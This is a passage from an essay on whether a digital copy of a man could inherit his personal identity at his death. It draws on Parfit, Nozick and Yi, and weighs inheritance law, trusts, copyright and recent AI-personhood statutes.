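This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks distant facts could never matter to identity. But a banknote's origin is fixed on the day somebody prints it, and a forgery doesn't become genuine when the real note burns. Externalism might explain why BioDave's survival made DigiDave a new person on the day of the scan. It doesn't explain how that person could become Dave 35 years later, since an externalist also has to say what happened to the man who was doing the tax return.

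DigiDave might also ask what he would gain from BioDave's death. Nozick thought it would be unreasonable for someone about to split in two to pay a lot of money to have one of the resulting people eliminated, even though on his own theory this would save the person's life by preventing a tie. Noonan's explanation is that there would be fewer people, but nobody would live any longer. Likewise, BioDave's death wouldn't lengthen DigiDave's life, even if it meant that DigiDave now counted as Dave.

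### A copy that nobody starts until the funeral

BioDave could avoid the overlap by storing the scan and leaving instructions to start the program when he dies. No DigiDave would exist before then, so nobody would have to stop being himself to become Dave.

Yi (2013), in *Delayed Fission and the Standard Psychological View of Personal Identity*, examines a similar case, except that the original is still alive when the copy appears. A machine scans a man, he goes on with his life, and technicians later build a replica from the scan. Yi asks what someone who accepts the no-branching clause can say about whether the man before the scan, the man between the scan and the building of the replica, and the man who lives on beside the replica are the same person. Answering yes or no for each pair gives eight possible combinations. Three contradict themselves, and two have all the faults of another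 combination and more, which leaves three.

The man might have ended at the scan, or he might last until the replica appears. Neither is easier to believe here than in the case where the technicians started DigiDave five years late. If the scan ended him only because somebody later built the replica, then BioDave at 60 can't know whether he is the man who married his wife until he learns whether anyone ever starts the program.

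Yi imagines that if the scanned man lasts until the replica appears, he may be talking to a friend at that moment. He begins a sentence and somebody else finishes it, though neither the speaker nor the friend notices anything. Yi adds that the replica isn't a proper rival to the man mid-sentence, because its thoughts came from the scan, not from anything he has thought since.

The natural answer is that the man survives in his own body and the replica is somebody new. Yi thinks a purely psychological theory can't give this answer either. If the replica appears only a few seconds after the scan, it is psychologically almost as close to the earlier man as he is himself, and the main difference left is that he has the old body. The answer looks worse if surgeons put the two halves of his brain into two new bodies and one half wakes up a few seconds before the other, because whoever woke first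 would be the original.

Yi concludes that the psychological view with a no-branching rule cannot explain delayed copying well. The argument doesn't affect a biological theorist, who is willing to rely on the body, or Lewis, who thinks there were two people from the beginning.

If technicians start the program only when BioDave dies, most of these troubles go away. BioDave and DigiDave are never alive together, so a theory that rules out only simultaneous rivals can allow that both are Dave. It would be as if Dave had lost his body and 35 years of memories in one night. Something similar happens to Schwitzgebel's Shriya when her friends restore her from a backup, though she loses only five months. Such a theory would make the promise of survival true for BioDave, at least in a thin sense, since he would survive as a man who thinks Ruth is six and has never heard of her children.

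Even then, DigiDave's identity would depend on exactly when the program started. If a technician started it a minute after BioDave's heart stopped, DigiDave would be Dave, but if the technician mistakenly started it a minute before, DigiDave would be somebody else, even though the program would run in exactly the same way. Nozick would allow a minute's overlap, but the same problem would arise at the limit of whatever overlap he allowed. Doctors might also restart BioDave's heart ten minutes later, and then there would be two candidates for being Dave.

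A stored scan also can't do work such as preparing tax returns. BioDave could run one copy as a worker and keep another in storage for himself, but this would be very bad for the worker. When BioDave died, the stored copy would be closer to Dave at 40 than the worker, who would have had 35 more years of experience. If either copy took Dave's place as his closest continuer, it would be the stored one, which had done no work.

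### Would it help to keep the copy up to date?

The 35-year gap makes DigiDave a poor continuation of the man who dies. BioDave could close the gap by updating DigiDave every night, and there are two ways to do this.

One option is to scan BioDave at midnight and replace the program with the new version. If BioDave dies at three the next afternoon, the copy on the server lacks only his last 15 hours. It remembers Ruth's wedding and BioDave's illness, and its overlap with him falls between the one hour and two days that Nozick considered. Psychologically, this copy would continue BioDave about as well as a man continues his earlier self after a blow to the head erases his memory of an afternoon.

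But the copy who heard the promise was deleted long ago. Over 35 years, BioDave would have replaced his worker more than 12,000 times, and each worker would have lost his own day when the next one took over. A copy who sees deletion as forgetting might not mind this, but one who doesn't would learn every morning that he had until midnight to earn a reward that would go to somebody else. The difficulty about noon also remains, because at 11:59 the copy and BioDave are still two people, even if they differ only in how they spent the morning.

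The other way is to add BioDave's new memories to DigiDave's without erasing anything. Nobody has a method for combining memories from two minds. If it worked, DigiDave at 75 would remember two lives, one as BioDave and one as BioDave's employee. A psychological theorist would have to take his claim to be BioDave much more seriously, because part of him would now come from BioDave's later years, making him a continuer of the man who dies and not only of Dave at 40. But his closest predecessor would still be himself the day before, with all his memories of both lives, since BioDave would supply only a part of him.

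Greg Egan's short story "Learning to Be Me" (1990) imagines a copy that is meant never to diverge from its original. Everybody has a device in their skull, called the jewel, which receives the same sensory inputs as the brain and learns to produce the same outputs. Usually in their twenties, people have surgeons connect the jewel to the body and destroy the brain. Most people don't worry about the operation, but the narrator is frightened and runs away from his. He eventually agrees to have it. Two months before the new date, the device that keeps the jewel in step with his brain breaks down. He discovers that he can't control his body, and realizes that he is the jewel. He lets the surgeons destroy the brain, and looks forward to immortality.

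The story is fiction and proves nothing about real minds, but it shows why perfect agreement wouldn't make two minds one. If the jewel is conscious, it and the brain have been two minds all along, like Gäb's two linked brains, and the breakdown only lets one of them find out. The jewel doesn't become the original man when the surgeons destroy his brain, just as DigiDave doesn't become BioDave at noon. A jewel would also be useless as a servant, because a copy that works for BioDave has to do and think things that he doesn't, such as sorting his records while he is at the beach.

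BioDave could outlive his brain if the computer were part of his own mind. One forum writer, who regards ordinary uploading as death, suggested connecting a computer to the brain so that a person could consciously use it, then enlarging it until most of his thinking happened there. When his brain died, he would lose only a small part of himself, which the writer expected to be like minor brain damage. The person survives because there is one mind throughout, as in gradual uploading. But this also means there would be no DigiDave to do BioDave's paperwork in return for a promise of his place.

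The same writer noticed that this is harder to separate from copying than it looks. If the period of shared thinking gets steadily shorter, the computer eventually takes over at the instant the brain dies. If instead the original is killed a year after a separate copy is made, then a week after, then a day after, the copy eventually starts at the instant the brain dies. The two series end in the same operation, although one seemed like survival and the other like murder. This is a real puzzle about destructive uploading, but it doesn't help DigiDave, who is 35 years away from that point.

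BioDave and DigiDave could also live apart for most of that time and merge their minds shortly before BioDave's death, if engineers ever found out how. The combined person would remember both lives and could survive the death of BioDave's body. Parfit could say that both men had what matters in survival, at least to a considerable degree, but numerical identity would be no easier to establish than before, since two people can't both be identical with one. Merging would come closer to keeping the promise than anything else BioDave could do. However, he would have to do it while he was alive, and he would gain DigiDave's memories of working for him for 35 years, including DigiDave's opinions of him.

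### What each theory makes of the promise

The table assumes that DigiDave is conscious, that he starts work the day after the scan, and that nobody updates him. BioDave's promise, "you will inherit my identity when I die", gives DigiDave nothing new if he already has whatever the theory could give him. Only one theory in the table clearly makes him Dave after the death but not before it, and it does so only by replacing the man BioDave made the promise to. On a further-fact view, the further fact might conceivably pass to the server at noon, but nobody, including DigiDave, could check.

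| Theory | Is DigiDave Dave before the death? | Is he Dave after it? | The promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological view | No | No | False |
| Psychological view with a no-branching clause | No, and neither is BioDave | No, because Dave ended when the copy began | False |
| Closest continuer, followed from moment to moment | No | No | False |
| Closest continuer, compared each time with Dave at 40 | No, if BioDave stays closer | Yes, if DigiDave is still close enough | True of Dave, but the copy who worked for it has ended |
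| Closest continuer, favouring whoever lasts longest | Yes, if he stays close enough and far outlasts BioDave | Yes, on the same condition | Empty if he meets the condition, otherwise false |
| Lewis's two men in one body | Yes, he is one of the two | Yes | Empty |
| Parfit's relation R | Not identical, but related by R to Dave at 40 | The same as before | False about identity, empty about R |
| Branching identity | Yes, in a sense looser than numerical identity | Yes, in the same sense | Empty |
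| Walker's types and tokens | Same type, different token | The same as before | Empty about the type, false about the token |
| Further-fact view | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell | Possibly true, but impossible to check |

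## What can pass to the copy at death if identity cannot?

DigiDave probably can't become Dave when BioDave dies, but BioDave might still leave him something worth having. Parfit thought a dying man could even keep nearly everything that matters in survival without surviving. In his Branch-Line Case, a man often travels to Mars by teletransporter, but one day he presses the button and nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner has created a replica of him on Mars without destroying him, but has damaged his heart, so he will die within a few days.

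The man talks to his replica on a screen. The replica tries to comfort him with the thoughts the man once offered a dying friend, and the man is sad to find how little they help. The replica then promises to carry on the man's life. He loves the man's wife, will look after the children with her, and will finish the man's book, since he has all the drafts and the same intentions. The man admits that this is slightly better than simply dying.

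Parfit argued that dying and leaving a copy is about as good as ordinary survival. If that is right, it might not matter much to BioDave that he can't pass his identity to DigiDave.

### Why would a replica be enough?

The argument starts from fission, in which a man's brain is divided between two bodies. He can't be identical with both of the resulting people, but his relation to each would have been enough if the other had died. As Parfit put it, "Two does not equal zero." The man has lost nothing he had reason to want, so relation R was what mattered all along.

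The replica on Mars has none of the man's brain, so Parfit also has to show that relation R is enough without it. We would happily replace our other organs with ones that worked as well. Parfit argues that the brain matters more because it carries our memories and character, so it would stop being special if something else carried them equally well. He compares the replica to an artificial eye that gives a blind person accurate sight. Someone might still prefer to keep his old brain, as he might prefer his actual wedding ring to an exact duplicate, but Parfit thinks this preference is reasonable only if it is mild.

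That leaves the few days when both men are alive. Parfit uses the examples of the sleeping pill and the divided physics exam to argue that such a short overlap makes little difference.

Lewis denied that fission separates identity from relation R. If two men shared a body before the operation, each survives it as himself. Parfit responded that, before the division, the first man's present stage seems to be related by R to the second man's future stage, because the two men share that present stage. If so, the first man is related in the way that matters to a future that isn't his own, and relation R can hold without identity.

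*Fission, sameness, and survival* objects that relation R also holds across the two branches. The replica's memories come from the man as he was when he pressed the button that morning, before he learned that he was dying. Parfit says the dying man must direct his concern back to the morning and then forward along the replica's life, and admits that this is difficult. If a connection that runs back and then forward counts as survival, the man survives as someone already alive and talking to him, which is not what people ordinarily mean by the word. If only forward connections count, nothing he has thought since the morning reaches the replica. Parfit could accept this and say that the man loses only a few days of thoughts. That answer seems fair for a few days, but becomes less convincing as the overlap gets longer.

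The conclusion may also be less comforting than it sounds. Parfit (1987), in *A Response*, pointed out that if having a replica is as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is no better than having a replica, and we lack the special connection we think we have with our future selves. He found this liberating and became less afraid of death, but the study of Tibetan monastics gives little reason to expect that others would.

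The comparison with a wedding ring is the least convincing part of the argument. Suppose somebody offers to exchange BioDave for an exact replica. His wife, Helen, would hardly treat her wish to keep him as a mild sentimental preference. She could refuse without believing in souls, because she loves him and not just anyone like him. BioDave may feel the same way about himself.

### What BioDave gains from a successor

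Even if every step of the argument works, it does not help BioDave much. Parfit considered a replica who had lived his own life for 40 years before the original died, and agreed that this was better than ordinary death but "not nearly as good as ordinary survival". BioDave and DigiDave live apart for 35 years, and DigiDave experiences many more than that if he runs fast.

BioDave can still gain in another way. Parfit distinguishes direct concern about one's future, such as the fear of pain and death, from derivative concern, which comes from caring about other things. BioDave wants to live partly because he wants to finish his book and protect his family. DigiDave could do some of this after BioDave's death, even if he isn't the same person as BioDave. A good historian and a kind uncle might do just as well. DigiDave has the advantage of having started with Dave's aims, but he may have lost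 some of them, and he hasn't seen the notes BioDave has made in archives since the upload.

BioDave could also survive in a weaker sense, as people survive in their letters. *Survival as a Digital Ghost* (Steinhart, 2007) describes a program that is an "animated auto-biography" of a dead person. Its diary is a large table with a row for each recorded moment and columns for data such as location, photographs, phone calls and heart rate. A second program, the animator, uses the diary to reconstruct what it was like to be that person at any age a visitor chooses.

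DigiDave has Dave's memories of his first 40 years, but he knows almost nothing about the next 35. If BioDave left him a thorough record, DigiDave could tell the grandchildren about their grandfather's retirement. Steinhart proposes testing a digital ghost by having a close friend or relative exchange typed messages with it and seeing whether they mistake it for the person. Without the record, DigiDave would fail as soon as Helen mentioned a holiday from BioDave's fifties. With it he might pass, but he would know about the holiday only from the record, as a biographer would.

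### An heir doesn't have to be the dead man

BioDave's death gives DigiDave no more of relation R than he already had. He lacks Dave's position in the world, including the house, the bank account and people who treat him as Dave, so legal help would be more useful to him than a theory of identity.

The law has long allowed one person to take over a dead person's legal position without being that person. In civil-law countries such as France and Germany, the whole estate, including its debts, passes to the heirs at the moment of death, without a separate transfer of each item. This is called universal succession. If a tenant owed BioDave 5,000 and BioDave owed a bank 20,000, his heir can collect from the tenant and takes on the debt to the bank. Heirs can refuse the inheritance, and can usually limit what they pay to what the estate is worth. In England and most of the United States, an executor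 or administrator pays the debts first and then distributes what remains.

French lawyers traditionally say that an heir continues the person of the deceased, though they don't mean that the heir becomes that person. This doctrine is probably the closest the law comes to BioDave's promise. But BioDave could make a stranger his heir, so DigiDave gains no legal advantage from his memories.

Some of what BioDave had can't go to any heir:

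| What BioDave had | What happens to it when he dies |
|---|---|
| House, savings and belongings | They pass to his heirs |
| Debts | The estate pays them, or the heirs take them on |
| Contracts | Many continue, but those for his personal services usually end |
| His writings | The copyright passes, but the heir does not become their author |
| His name | Relatives may share it and others can often adopt it, but it proves nothing about who they are |
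| Public office, vote, driving licence, lifetime pension | They end |
| Marriage | It ends, and Helen becomes a widow |
| Legal parenthood | No heir becomes his children's father |
| Friendships | His friends decide whether to befriend the heir |

Criminal guilt doesn't pass to an heir, but it might pass to a copy. Parfit imagines that he committed a crime before the scan and that the authorities catch his replica, Backup. The judge agrees that Backup is not Parfit, but gives him a life sentence because he has all the normal psychological connections with Parfit. Backup protests that he didn't choose those connections and can't deserve punishment for something that happened before he existed.

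Most people would side with Backup. Parfit thinks this is because they believe guilt requires a deep further fact of identity, and he warns that if it does, and there is no such fact, nobody deserves punishment for anything. In practice, if DigiDave claims the house because he remembers buying it, he will find it awkward to disown a fraud he remembers committing. He would do better to claim the house as an heir, because his right to it would then come from BioDave's will rather than his memories.

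### Can a program inherit?

An heir has to be a legal person, meaning someone or something that can hold rights and duties. Companies are legal persons, but AI systems currently are not. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), legislators in 12 American states have introduced bills since 2022 to keep AI systems from becoming legal persons. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted theirs between 2022 and 2024, and Tennessee followed in April 2026.

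The sponsors were thinking of AI chief executives, chatbots standing for election and people harmed by AI companions rather than uploads (Tennessee House Republican Caucus, *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths*, 2026), but their wording would cover an upload. FastDemocracy (2025) summarises the enacted law as excluding artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and "any type of machine" from "person". DigiDave might deny that he is artificial intelligence, because nobody designed his mind, but he could hardly deny that he is a program running on hardware. The bill as filed in the Tennessee General Assembly also defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. The law firm Orrick reports that the law excludes AI from "human being", "life" and "natural person" too, while FastDemocracy lists only "person".

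Utah's law leaves slightly more room for argument. Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids governmental entities to grant or recognize legal personhood in artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, plants, weather and several other things. The definitions in Counsel Stack's *Utah Statutes* (2026) count courts as governmental entities and limit "human being" to *Homo sapiens*, but the chapter doesn't define artificial intelligence. DigiDave could argue that an emulated human mind is neither artificial in the relevant sense nor inanimate, though a judge would probably disagree. In Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), an animal-rights group asked a Utah court to strike the law down as vague and unconstitutional.

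The definition in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* fits an upload best. It covers "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". DigiDave might object that he is an emulation and not a simulation, but a court would be unlikely to accept the distinction. The bill would declare all such systems nonsentient, so being conscious wouldn't help him. It would also stop him from owning property, marrying or managing a company. His earnings would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or running him. If that was BioDave, BioDave's heirs would inherit DigiDave's savings with the rest of the estate.

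Ohio had not enacted the bill by September 2026, but the Missouri House's *HB 1769* proposes similar rules. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises bills of this kind because they don't expire, require no scientific review, and don't distinguish today's AI from whatever comes later. If human uploads arrive in a few decades, rules written for chatbots may still apply to them.

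There are also reasons to be cautious about making uploads legal persons. AI Frontiers notes that somebody could copy a digital person many times and give every copy a vote. Inheritance raises a similar problem. If BioDave leaves the house "to my copy" but was secretly running ten copies, all ten will remember being promised the house. A careful will would identify one of them, perhaps by the date he started running and a log of everything since.

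Other laws on digital replicas mostly protect people's faces and voices. According to Orrick, a Tennessee law lets people sue anyone who knowingly publishes a person's voice or likeness without authorization, or who distributes a tool made mainly to produce one. California requires film-makers to get consent from whoever holds a dead celebrity's rights before using a digital replica of the celebrity. DigiDave speaks with Dave's voice, so BioDave should authorize this in writing in case somebody objects after BioDave dies.

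Australia has no general right of this kind. Potter (2026), in *An ‘AI Afterlife’ Is Now A Real Option*, discusses services that let people prepare an AI twin before they die, so that their relatives can talk to it afterwards. Potter advises customers to read the company's terms, because the law leaves so much to the contract. None of these rules would let DigiDave inherit, because they treat a replica as something that other people make and use.

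### A trust, a company or a friend

BioDave could leave the property to a human trustee, who might also enforce his other promises. An ordinary private trust needs a beneficiary who can enforce it, and in Tennessee DigiDave couldn't do that. But many American states have adopted some version of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that allows a trust for a purpose instead of a person. The purpose could be to keep a particular program running. Such a trust can normally last up to 21 years, and BioDave can name somebody to enforce it. On the earlier figures, running DigiDave in pleasant surroundings costs 21,900 a year. At 3% interest, a fund of about 338,000 would pay for 21 years, compared with 730,000 to run him indefinitely.

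Such a trust would treat DigiDave much like a vintage car that BioDave wanted maintained. A court might reduce the fund if it thought DigiDave's upkeep needed less money. Nobody would have to keep DigiDave running after 21 years, though some states allow longer periods and the Cayman Islands allow such trusts to last indefinitely. BioDave would therefore have to choose carefully where to set up the trust.

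A company could own the house, and DigiDave could try to run the company. According to AI Frontiers, the personhood laws don't settle whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation, though Ohio's bill would stop DigiDave from being an officer, director or manager. Somebody also has to own the shares. If BioDave's daughter Ruth owned them, she could replace the management and sell the house. The company's rules might require a human director to follow DigiDave's instructions, but the director would have legal duties to the company and might refuse.

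The simplest arrangement would be to leave the house to a friend who agrees to do as DigiDave asks. The friend might keep his word for decades, but he might also die, go bankrupt or get tired of taking instructions, and DigiDave couldn't sue him.

All three arrangements make DigiDave depend on another human's promise. The trust is probably the safest, because somebody else would have a legal right to complain if the trustee broke that promise.

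### The house, the widow and the book

Suppose BioDave dies at 75, leaving Helen, whom Dave married before the scan; Ruth, now 41; and a son, Tom, born when BioDave was 45. His estate is worth 720,000, made up of a house worth 600,000 and savings of 200,000, less debts of 80,000. His will leaves all of it to DigiDave and names no substitute.

In Tennessee, the gift would probably fail because DigiDave is not a person. The estate would then pass as if there were no will, and Helen, Ruth and Tom would get 240,000 each. DigiDave had worked for 35 years in the hope of inheriting the house, but he would get nothing, and the three would inherit him along with the computer he runs on.

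DigiDave might not get the house even if the law recognized him as a person. French law reserves two-thirds of the estate for the children when there are two, so BioDave would have to leave 480,000 to his children and could leave DigiDave only 240,000. In England, BioDave could leave him everything, but Helen could ask a court for reasonable provision and would very likely get it. In most American states, a widow can claim a share whatever the will says, but adult children usually can't.

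Ruth and Tom might also think it unfair to lose their inheritance to their father's copy. DigiDave could reply that he earned it. That would be a good argument for paying him what BioDave owed him, but not for giving him the whole estate.

DigiDave remembers Ruth at six, and she may be glad to meet someone who remembers her childhood as her father did. Tom was born after the scan, so to him DigiDave is a stranger who sounds like his father. BioDave can introduce his children to DigiDave and ask all three to be kind to each other, but he can't make either child accept another father.

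DigiDave has even less claim on Helen. He remembers their wedding, but he missed 35 years of her marriage to BioDave. In Parfit's story, the replica expects to live with the dead man's wife, and Parfit adds that friends and relatives may never know he is somebody else. Helen will know, because she will have buried her husband. She might enjoy talking to DigiDave, find it unbearable, or marry someone else, and he would have no right to object. If the law allowed uploads to marry, he could propose to her, but she would be free to refuse.

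The canal book is easier to hand over. Suppose Dave had written half of it by age 40, and BioDave kept collecting notes but wrote no more. DigiDave then remembers writing every finished page. The copyright in those pages passes with BioDave's estate, so DigiDave needs the heirs' permission to publish them, which BioDave could arrange in his will.

The chapters DigiDave adds might have no copyright. As JURIST's commentators explain, the United States Copyright Office registers only works created by a human being. Potter thinks Australian law would probably treat material generated by an AI twin as having no author. In a 2020 case, a court in Shenzhen found that stories by a program called Dreamwriter were original enough for copyright, but it gave the rights to Tencent, the program's creator. DigiDave seems to have a better claim to be an author than Dreamwriter, since he would write the chapters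 much as Dave would have, but no court has had to decide whether an upload can be an author. If DigiDave mainly wants people to read about canals, he can publish the book even if his chapters have no copyright.

BioDave could therefore keep part of his promise without taking the house from his family. He has 120,000 in savings after his debts. DigiDave would cost about 7,300 a year to run at a third of ordinary speed, assuming his costs fall in proportion, and a fund of about 112,500 would run him for 21 years. He would experience seven years, which should be long enough to finish a history of canals.
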